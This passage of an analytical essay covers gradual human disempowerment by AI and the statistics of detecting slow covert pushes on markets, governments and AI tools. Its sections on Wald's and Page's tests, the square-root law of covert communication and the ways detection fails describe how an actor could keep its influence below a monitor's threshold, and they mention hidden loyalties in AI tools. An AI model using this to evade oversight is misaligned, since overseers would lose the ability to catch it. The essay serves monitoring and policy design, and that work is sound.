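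In a simple model from the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. Even people who grew richer could lose influence. They might live well on investments or state payments while AI systems decided what the economy produced. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

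Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people's influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. The example shows that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but it is weak evidence about whether AI systems could take power from humans, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

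Culture depends on people as well. Ideas can harm the communities that hold them, but a community ruined by its beliefs tends to lose out to others, and the beliefs disappear with it. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems produced and consumed most writing and art. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their accounts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Nobody planned this, and it has done little harm.

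Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, which limits how badly they can treat those people. AI could remove this limit even if no leader set out to escape it. Governments would automate their armies to keep up with rivals, and would automate their offices to save money. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not understand them without AI help.

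Keeping people in their jobs might not be enough to preserve human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

### How one loss can lead to another

A government that still serves its citizens could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem instead of solving it, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains power over what they read.

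Companies can also use economic power to change laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If AI made companies richer and less dependent on workers, they could lobby for rules that let them automate further. All these links are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Human influence would keep shrinking only if each round of this cycle took away more of it than people won back.

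Chin and colleagues add that humanity has no central authority that sets its goals. Humanity's resilience has come from many separate parts that fail for different reasons. If organisations all relied on similar AI systems, humanity would lose some of this protection.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different way for small harms to add up. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She uses "decisive" to mean abrupt, but both kinds of catastrophe would be decisive in the sense used in the earlier sections, because nobody could undo either.

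Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust one another riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

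What accumulates here is fragility. A simple model shows how this could matter. Let *r* be society's resilience, and suppose that the chance of a shock large enough to cause collapse in a given year is

*p* = *e*^(−*r*)

If *r* starts at 7, the chance is about 0.09% a year. Suppose lesser harms then reduce *r* slightly each year.

| Yearly loss of resilience | Chance of collapse in the 40th year | Chance of collapse at some point in 40 years |
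|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 38% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a society could seem stable for decades while its risk grew. A loss of 0.1 raises the yearly chance of collapse by about a tenth, which nobody would notice from one year to the next. In the table, if people repair half of each year's damage, the chance of collapse over the whole period falls from 38% to 11%.

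Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity recovered when civilisations collapsed in the past. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but societies recovered from it, so it does not support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

Her scenario is also only partly unplanned. Someone organises the cyberattack, and others deliberately spread propaganda or spy on citizens, but nobody plans the combined weakness that makes the attack so destructive.

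### Jedlička's critique

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts portray people as too passive. He says they include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out the feedback that would slow the process. He calls this a form of technological determinism, because in them technology advances and society just absorbs the consequences.

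Jedlička first objects that the accounts ignore how people interpret events. People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The public's response to AI will therefore depend on which explanations people accept. Jedlička notes that whether people blame AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

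People who share an explanation can also organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and some activists have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence.

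Jedlička doubts that the same loss of influence would occur everywhere, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies.

He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which fear or hope about advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the technology arrives. A prediction that people will lose control might then alarm them into preventing that loss.

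The critique somewhat overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback would stop containing the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but argue that AI would weaken all of them. So the main disagreement is about whether people would resist while they still had enough leverage to succeed.

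Jedlička's historical examples don't settle this. The machine-breakers show that people resist new technology, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Some of the social processes he describes could even speed up disempowerment. For example, people may become attached to AI companions and defend them against restrictions. His paper gives good reasons to expect disempowerment to proceed less smoothly, but it does not show that the outcome would be safer.

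Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh seems to have replied publicly. Kulveit had already answered a related objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People often tell him that governments can correct the economy, or that culture can correct governments. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, but says that all these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who counts on one healthy institution to save the rest, but it does not address a mass movement that changes several institutions at once.

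*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why such a movement might come too late. It argues that institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will use it less, until people lack the expertise to challenge AI's decisions. Like the accounts that Jedlička criticises, the paper offers an argument but no evidence that this has happened.

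In a LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant called current technical plans necessary but insufficient, and another replied that corrigible AI, which accepts human correction, was suited to this kind of problem. Corrigible AI would let people change course, but even if the hammer maker's robots obeyed every instruction, the owner would still have to choose between keeping the staff and keeping the business.

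### Does the critique apply to a deliberate actor?

Jedlička's point about resistance applies even more strongly to a deliberate actor, because opponents have someone to blame, which they lack when the cause is competition. Péter Magyar, for example, could campaign to vote Orbán out of office. The differences between countries also limit an ambitious leader, since controlling one government does not bring control of the others. If people expect a power grab, they may act early enough to prevent it, as the allies in Svolik's model would if they could see what the dictator was doing.

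The charge of technological determinism fits accounts of deliberate power grabs less well, because people in those accounts already have choices, and some accounts include opponents who fail. A deliberate actor can also adapt to resistance by waiting, dividing its opponents or offering them something. Competition cannot adapt in this way, although the competing companies can.

Schelling's intruder benefits when each step looks like an accident, and an executive benefits when each step looks like ordinary competition. But people can also see a plan where there isn't one, and get angry at one company for doing what all its rivals do.

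### What social media can show

Nobody has observed a society losing its influence to AI, so researchers look for precedents. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that social media can show which processes to look for, but does not prove that AI will have the same effects.

One of its lessons is that a pattern can be harmful even if every part of it is acceptable. A feed may contain no post that breaks the rules and still show someone a very narrow range of opinion for years. The paper also cites a study in which people whose posts expressing moral outrage won approval were more likely to express outrage later. A platform that ranks posts by engagement could encourage this without anyone intending to make users angrier, though the study measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt.

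The size of such effects is much harder to establish, partly because averages can hide opposite results. In research on adolescents, social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. It is also hard to separate cause from effect. A four-week trial of chatbots found no significant effects from the type of conversation participants were assigned, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

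The comparison is weaker still for whole societies, because these studies concern individual users, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about economies and governments. Someone who dislikes a feed can close the app, but a company can't ignore a cheaper competitor and a government can't easily ignore a stronger army. Social media is therefore evidence that unplanned effects can accumulate, but not that they will become irreversible.

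### A plan, competition or both

Suppose a government replaces half its officials with one company's software over ten years. The minister may want staff who never disobey, or every department may be trying to save money. Or the departments may have started in order to save money, and the minister later saw how useful the change was. All three explanations fit the same purchases, but each calls for a different response.

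| | One actor's plan | Competition | An actor exploiting competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the steps point one way | The actor has a goal | Many organisations face similar pressures | Competition sets the direction and the actor reinforces it |
| What happens if the leading participant stops | The push mostly ends | Others take its place | The change continues, but with less direction |
| What might stop it | Restraining the actor | Rules that bind all competitors | Both |

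The easiest way to gain power may be to exploit a change that is already under way. Competition produces steps that people welcome, that lead in the same direction and that are hard to reverse, so it already meets most of the five premises in the first section. A president who wants an obedient army would not have to argue for replacing soldiers if rival countries were already doing it. He would only need to control the software, and perhaps block laws that would keep people in charge. Investigators looking for the cause of the change would find ordinary military competition.

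Punishing one company does little if competition is causing the loss of human influence. A regulator could break up the company that automates fastest, but its rivals would still have the same reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting AI's role in markets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They regard these measures mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopted such rules alone could also fall behind the others.

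Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should build in "strategic friction", points where a person has to take part. This would help people keep their skills as well as their authority. But it takes time, so a company under competitive pressure would probably need a rule that also applied to its competitors.

Measures against competition can also help someone who does plan to take power. A government could end a race between AI companies by taking control of all of them, but this would give its leader the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for sudden dangers from very powerful AI, but for accumulating harms she prefers a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share their findings. Such a network might act more slowly than a single agency, but a leader would have to capture many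 bodies to silence it.

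## When the accumulation can be detected

To stop a series of small steps, somebody has to notice that the system is behaving differently than it would on its own, show that a particular actor is responsible, and do both early enough to reverse the result. Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee succeeding at the others. European institutions knew who was rewriting Hungary's laws, but they recognised the pattern only after most of the entrenchment had happened. A storm's victims might know who seeded the clouds and still be unable to prove that the seeding moved the storm. Of these tasks, statisticians understand noticing best. An observer who knows how the system normally behaves can calculate how long it will take to detect a push.

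### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets an observer decide between two explanations as the data arrive, instead of collecting a fixed amount first. In the first section's model without decay, the observer has to decide whether each movement of the system is only noise, with a standard deviation of 1, or noise plus the push of 0.01. The test works as follows:

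1. The observer records the latest movement and calculates how probable it would be with the push, divided by how probable it would be without it. This is the likelihood ratio.
2. The observer adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the noise is normally distributed, that means adding 0.01 × movement − 0.00005.
3. If the total reaches 2.94, the observer concludes that somebody is pushing. If it falls to −2.94, the observer concludes that nobody is. Otherwise the observer waits for the next movement.

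The limits depend on the error rates the observer will accept. The value 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19 (0.95/0.05), so the observer stops when the data are 19 times as probable under one explanation as under the other. This keeps the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real push at about 5% each.

Under a real push, each movement adds on average only half of (push/noise)², which here is 0.00005. When the test ends, the total averages 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. The average number of observations is therefore

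2.65 / (½ × (push/noise)²) = 5.3 × (noise/push)²

For a push that is 1% of the noise, this comes to 53,000 observations, or 145 years at one a day. For a push that is 10% of the noise, it is 530. A test that fixes the amount of data in advance would take about twice as long to achieve the same error rates. Statisticians have long used the formula as an approximation. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that for normally distributed noise it becomes exact as the push shrinks towards zero.

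Statisticians have shown that a version of this test could have given early warning about Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients. The case suited the test unusually well because other doctors' death rates supplied a baseline and the records linked each death to a doctor.

### What the actor gains before detection

In the model without decay, (noise/push)² is also the number of steps before the accumulated push equals the noise. Detection therefore takes 5.3 times as long on average, whatever the size of the push. If an actor used AI to take ten steps a day, the accumulated push would equal the noise after 100 days, and an observer with daily data would need 530 days on average to detect it.

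This delay matters if the outcome can be settled in the meantime. Suppose the actor wins if the system is above 100 at some deadline, such as an election. The table shows how the actor's chances of winning depend on the deadline.

| Steps before the deadline | Accumulated push divided by noise | Chance of ending above 100 without the actor | Chance with the actor | Chance that Wald's test has already revealed the push |
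|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 2% | 7% | Practically 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 31% | 93% | 45% |
| 90,000 | 3 | 37% | 99.6% | 82% |

With a deadline after 10,000 steps, the actor triples its chance of winning and almost certainly escapes notice. Even a win would be weak evidence of a push. The system is only 1.65 times as likely to stand at exactly 100 at the deadline with a push as without one. An observer who had put the probability of a push at 50% would raise it only to 62%.

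By the time the actor's push is three times the noise, the observer has probably detected it. An actor can therefore shift the odds a great deal without being detected, but one who wants to be nearly certain of the outcome has to accept a high risk of discovery.

Decay helps the observer. It keeps the accumulated push small, but an observer who knows the decay rate can correct for it and still needs only 53,000 observations on average. If the actor overcomes 5% decay by taking sixteen steps a day, the accumulated push gets close to the size of the noise within two months, and the observer detects it after about 207 days on average.

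### Page's test

Wald's test suits an observer who suspects that the pushing began on a particular date. Usually nobody knows when, or whether, it began. If the observer starts the test years too early, the running total may fall to the lower limit before the pushing begins.

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It uses the same running total, but the observer resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so quiet years do not make a later push harder to detect. The test also has no lower limit, so the observer keeps watching until the total reaches an upper threshold and then raises an alarm.

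*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares each observation with a limit and ignores all earlier ones. A factory might use one to flag any measurement three standard deviations above normal. With that limit, the chart is nearly useless for detecting a push of 0.01, because the alarm would go off about once every 717 steps with the push and once every 741 steps without it. An observer who uses a Shewhart chart judges every step on its own, which is the mistake that salami tactics exploit.

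Page's test is the best possible in a specific sense. If the observer knows how the data behave before and after the change, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case. But the observer still has to choose a threshold. A higher one gives fewer false alarms and a longer wait for real ones. For a push of 0.01, the formulas that Ramtin and colleagues analyse give these averages:

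| Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Steps from the start of the push to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 88,000 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 322,000 | 41,000 |
| 4 | 992,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 2,850,000 | 80,000 |

Individual runs vary widely. Xie and colleagues simulate a push of 0.1 that starts at step 500 and is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 steps after the push begins, although the formula gives an average of 227. With a threshold of 1, a false alarm comes at step 112.

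An actor who knows how many false alarms the observer will tolerate can keep its pushes small enough that real alarms are not much more frequent than false ones. Suppose the observer accepts one false alarm every million steps. If the actor pushes by only 0.001 per step, a real alarm takes 564,000 steps on average. Ramtin and colleagues call such an actor covert.

However, pushing more gently does not always gain the actor more. In this example, the push totals 564 by the time of the average alarm. A stronger push of 0.0033 would trigger the alarm sooner but total about 770, the most that any steady push can achieve on average against this observer. This maximum grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. It is only about 77 against an observer who tolerates a false alarm every 10,000 steps. These figures assume that the observer knows what size of push to look for, but in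 practice the observer would have to guess.

### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers found a similar limit on how much information someone can send by radio without being noticed. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) imagine that Alice sends a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to work out whether she is transmitting. Both men hear her signal mixed with random noise.

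If Alice uses the channel *n* times, she can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √*n* while keeping Willie's test close to guesswork. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, either Willie eventually becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably. A transmission a hundred times as long can therefore hide only ten times as much information.

Willie's evidence grows with the number of transmissions, *n*, and with the square of their average power. To keep the total evidence constant as *n* grows, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√*n*. The information in each transmission falls by the same proportion, so the total she can send grows only as √*n*. Willie can enforce this limit just by measuring the average power.

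The same reasoning applies to an actor pushing a shared system. The observer's evidence is proportional to *n* × push², so each push has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* to stay hidden. The total push is then proportional to √*n*. The total noise is also proportional to √*n*, so the ratio of a hidden push to the noise can't keep growing as *n* increases.

The analogy has limits. Alice's signal averages zero and looks like extra noise, so Willie has to detect a slight increase in variation. A push in one direction changes the average, which is easier to detect. Over 10,000 observations, a hidden signal about a tenth as strong as the noise is roughly as hard to detect as a push a hundredth as strong as the noise. Alice also normally shares a secret with Bob that lets him read what Willie can't, whereas a market or an electorate can respond to a push without a shared secret. Finally, a message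 of a few hundred bits can be valuable however long it took to send, but a push that only matches the noise may still fail.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the same square-root limit for a broad class of other channels. But the limit is not universal: *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites a system in which a sender with a long enough secret key can hide information in the timing of a queue at a constant rate. The limit on a hidden push likewise depends on its assumptions, which real systems often violate.

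### What defeats detection

The biggest problem is usually the baseline, because both tests require the observer to know how the system would move without the actor. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single known distribution before the change and another after it. Engineers can design tests for a range of possible baselines, but *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) says these should perform worse than a test built for the correct baseline.

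An observer who estimates the baseline from history needs a very long record. With 10,000 earlier steps, the estimate of the system's natural drift has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the push. Reducing the error to a fifth of the push takes 250,000 steps, or 685 years of daily data, and the drift would have to stay constant throughout. Collecting more data after the actor starts doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the drift and the push combined. A comparison group helps much more. If similar towns, users or markets share the same drift but not the push, the difference between the groups reveals the push, as it did in the experiment on X's feed.

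Each observer may also see only part of what the actor does. Suppose an actor pushes a hundred towns by 1% of each town's noise. An observer in one town needs 53,000 observations to detect the push. If the noise in different towns is unrelated, averaging all hundred reduces it to a tenth, and observers who pool their data need only 530 observations from each town. If half of the variance comes from national events that affect every town, pooling only reduces the number to about 27,000.

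Pooling can also hide who depends on whom and who controls whom. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies entirely on one. Its total trade may be unchanged, but it is much more vulnerable. The paper also points out that shareholders can control companies through chains of ownership without holding a majority themselves. For example, an investor with 51% of a company that owns 51% of another can control both, even though the investor's own share of the second is only about 26%. To detect this, an observer needs to know how the companies are connected as well as the size of each stake.

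No statistical test helps if the actor controls the data and falsifies it. A platform that gave researchers a sample of its posts could leave out the ones it had promoted. Less drastically, the actor could stop measuring something or change its definition, which would break the data series an observer needs for a baseline.

An actor who steers by constant correction is also hard to catch, because a test for a steady push could miss pushes that keep changing direction, as they did in the Lorenz experiment. The observer would have to notice that something had stopped happening, such as the system's usual crossings between lobes. Someone watching a market or a parliament rarely knows the normal pattern well enough to do this.

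The observer has less time to detect a push when the system amplifies disturbances. Suppose the system's distance from zero grows by 1% at each step instead of fading. Noise alone then typically carries it 100 away from zero after about 270 steps, hundreds of times sooner than the observer could expect to detect a push of 0.01. Such a push raises the chance that the system ends on the actor's side only from 50% to about 55%, because the system amplifies the noise too. But an actor that could do this with little effort in many systems at once would win more of them than it lost, and no single system would provide enough data to show why.

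Finally, a ratchet may make a change permanent before the observer has enough evidence. In the earlier example, the system had to be above 100 at the deadline. If it only has to touch 100 once for the result to become permanent, the chance that it does so within 10,000 steps is 32% without the actor and 67% with it. If the actor only waits for a favorable random movement and locks it in, a test for a push will correctly find nothing. In systems with ratchets, observers should therefore pay more attention to acts that make changes hard to reverse, such as lengthening officials' terms or signing an exclusive contract. These acts are usually easier to see than a slight trend.

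### From a change to an actor

An alarm from Page's test means that the system's average movement has probably changed, but the cause could be a new technology, a recession or a different actor. Showing that a particular actor caused the change requires other evidence.

The best evidence comes from removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. The researchers who audited Grok could do this by deleting one line of its instructions. Investigators who cannot experiment may be able to compare the system's movements with a log of what the actor did. Suppose the actor intervened on half of all days, chosen at random, and added 0.01 each time. Comparing those days with the others requires about 212,000 days of data, four times as many as a test with a known baseline. But the investigators don't need to know the baseline, because both groups of days share it. They can also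 collect data much faster if the actor intervenes in many places at once.

Real actors do not act on random days. A company might advertise most when its sales are already rising, and investigators making the comparison would then credit the advertising for the trend. They can partly correct for this if they know what the actor knew when it decided to act. Evidence of that tends to be in the actor's own files, as a storm-seeding operator's forecasts would be.

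To attribute the result legally, a court may also need to know whether the actor intended it, or whether several companies acted together. The court can't establish that from a log of effects, but it might from messages discussing the plan. Under rules that apply regardless of intent, nobody has to prove what the actor intended.

### Rules that add up the steps

Company law has such a rule for creeping takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company by purchasing its shares a few at a time. According to *Regulatory Guide 6* (2026) from ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, the law generally prohibits anyone from raising their voting power above 20%. Conventus Law (2020) explains that the ban also covers any increase by someone whose voting power is already between 20% and 90%. A buyer who wants to go higher must normally make a bid open to all shareholders or get their approval.

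One of the exceptions is for small purchases, which the law firm Allens summarises in *Exceptions to the 20% rule* as up to 3% every six months, starting from above 19%. The limit dates back at least to the *Companies (Acquisition of Shares) Act 1980*.

The rule deals with several of these problems. The baseline is the buyer's own holding six months earlier, so nobody has to estimate it. A buyer can't avoid the limit by dividing a purchase into a hundred smaller ones, because the limit applies to their total. The law also covers some stakes that a buyer acquires through other companies. Nobody has to prove that the buyer wants control or that control would do any harm.

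But the rule limits only the speed of a takeover. A shareholder with 20% needs ten increases of 3 points, or about five years, to reach 50%, and can do this without making the other shareholders an equal offer. The Australian government once considered abolishing the exception for that reason. The case for keeping it is that the other shareholders can see the stake growing without a statistical test, and have five years to sell, organise or look for a rival bidder.

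Under Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state can breach an obligation through a "composite act", a series of actions or omissions that are wrongful when taken together. The breach occurs once there have been enough of them to constitute the wrong, but it then counts as having begun with the first. A state therefore gains less by spreading its conduct over many years, because a late finding can still cover the earliest acts.

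Under Article 15, a series of lawful acts is unlawful only if some other obligation prohibits the pattern itself, as the prohibition of apartheid does. A government that assembled a Frankenstate from respectable laws would be responsible for a composite act only if it had accepted an obligation not to create such a combination. The article is also used to judge what has already happened, and has no equivalent of the six-month limit that could slow a state down before the series is complete.

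### The cost of false alarms

Any rule that judges steps together will sometimes catch people who are not trying to gain power. An Australian investor who just thinks a company is a bargain must still observe the 3% limit. Statistical alarms have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a regulator uses tests with 5% error rates to monitor 1,000 markets, and someone is intervening in ten of them. The regulator would catch nine or ten of the real cases and raise about fifty false alarms, so about five in six of its alarms would be wrong.

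Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. With a threshold of 3, Page's test gives a false alarm in any one market only about once every 322,000 steps, but a regulator running it on daily data from 1,000 markets would get about one a year. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would also give every real actor more time before being detected.

The sensible threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads only to a request for documents, a false one does little harm and the regulator can set the threshold low. Breaking up a company or removing an official does much more damage if the suspicion is mistaken, so it should require stronger evidence. Regulators can use a sensitive test to decide where to look, then collect better evidence before they act. The Australian rule can be strict partly because its consequences are mild. The investor can wait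 six months, make a bid or ask the other shareholders for approval.

A government could also abuse sensitive monitoring by using it to investigate opposition groups, which take many small steps towards power too, and describing each investigation as a harmless check. Publishing the test and its threshold in advance would make this harder, but a covert actor could then work out how much it can do without being detected. For monitoring of governments and large companies, publication is probably still better, because a secret threshold gives whoever runs the test too much freedom to choose its targets.

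### Records that would make AI influence testable

AI makes the statistics easier in one respect, because it generates data quickly. An actor who needs 53,000 steps to move a system also produces 53,000 observations, and an AI tool can take that many steps in minutes. Suppose a rewriting tool shifts posts by an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect of individual edits has a standard deviation of 0.15. Wald's test would need about 530 edits to detect the bias. It is harder to get access to the edits and to set a fair standard for an unbiased edit.

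The most useful record for detecting the accumulation would be a random sample of the tool's inputs and outputs. Investigators would also need dated copies of the model and its instructions, so that they could rerun an old version with one element changed. Without the old version, they could show that the tool is biased today but not that it was biased before an election.

These records would show how a tool handles text, but not how it affects people. To measure its effect on people, a platform could withhold the tool from a small random group of users as a baseline. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in a single survey, with 5% error rates, takes about 216,000 people per group. Very large platforms have enough users, though persuading so many to answer a survey would be hard. Detecting a difference of 0.12, like the one in the experiment on X, takes about 1,500 per group.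 Like the feed experiments, this comparison would miss effects that spread from one user to another.

Where AI systems act on their own as buyers, advisers or officials' assistants, investigators would need to know which ones the same actor controls. Otherwise, a thousand copies working toward the same outcome would look like a thousand independent actors. A public body that relies on AI could record how many of its decisions depend on each supplier. Legislators could then write a rule like Australia's creep limit, requiring a review whenever one supplier's share of those decisions rose by more than a set amount in a year.

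Someone other than the actor has to be able to check that the records are genuine. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the logs later. This would prevent the company from changing old logs unnoticed, but not from leaving things out, so auditors would still need to compare the logs with the running system.

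Keeping such records is also risky, because users' drafts are private and a detailed log of who asked an AI for what would be valuable to the kind of leader the monitoring is meant to restrain. Small random samples with the names removed would be safer than complete logs, and they would often be enough because most of these tests need few observations. A hidden loyalty that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to trace, because a random sample might contain no examples of it.
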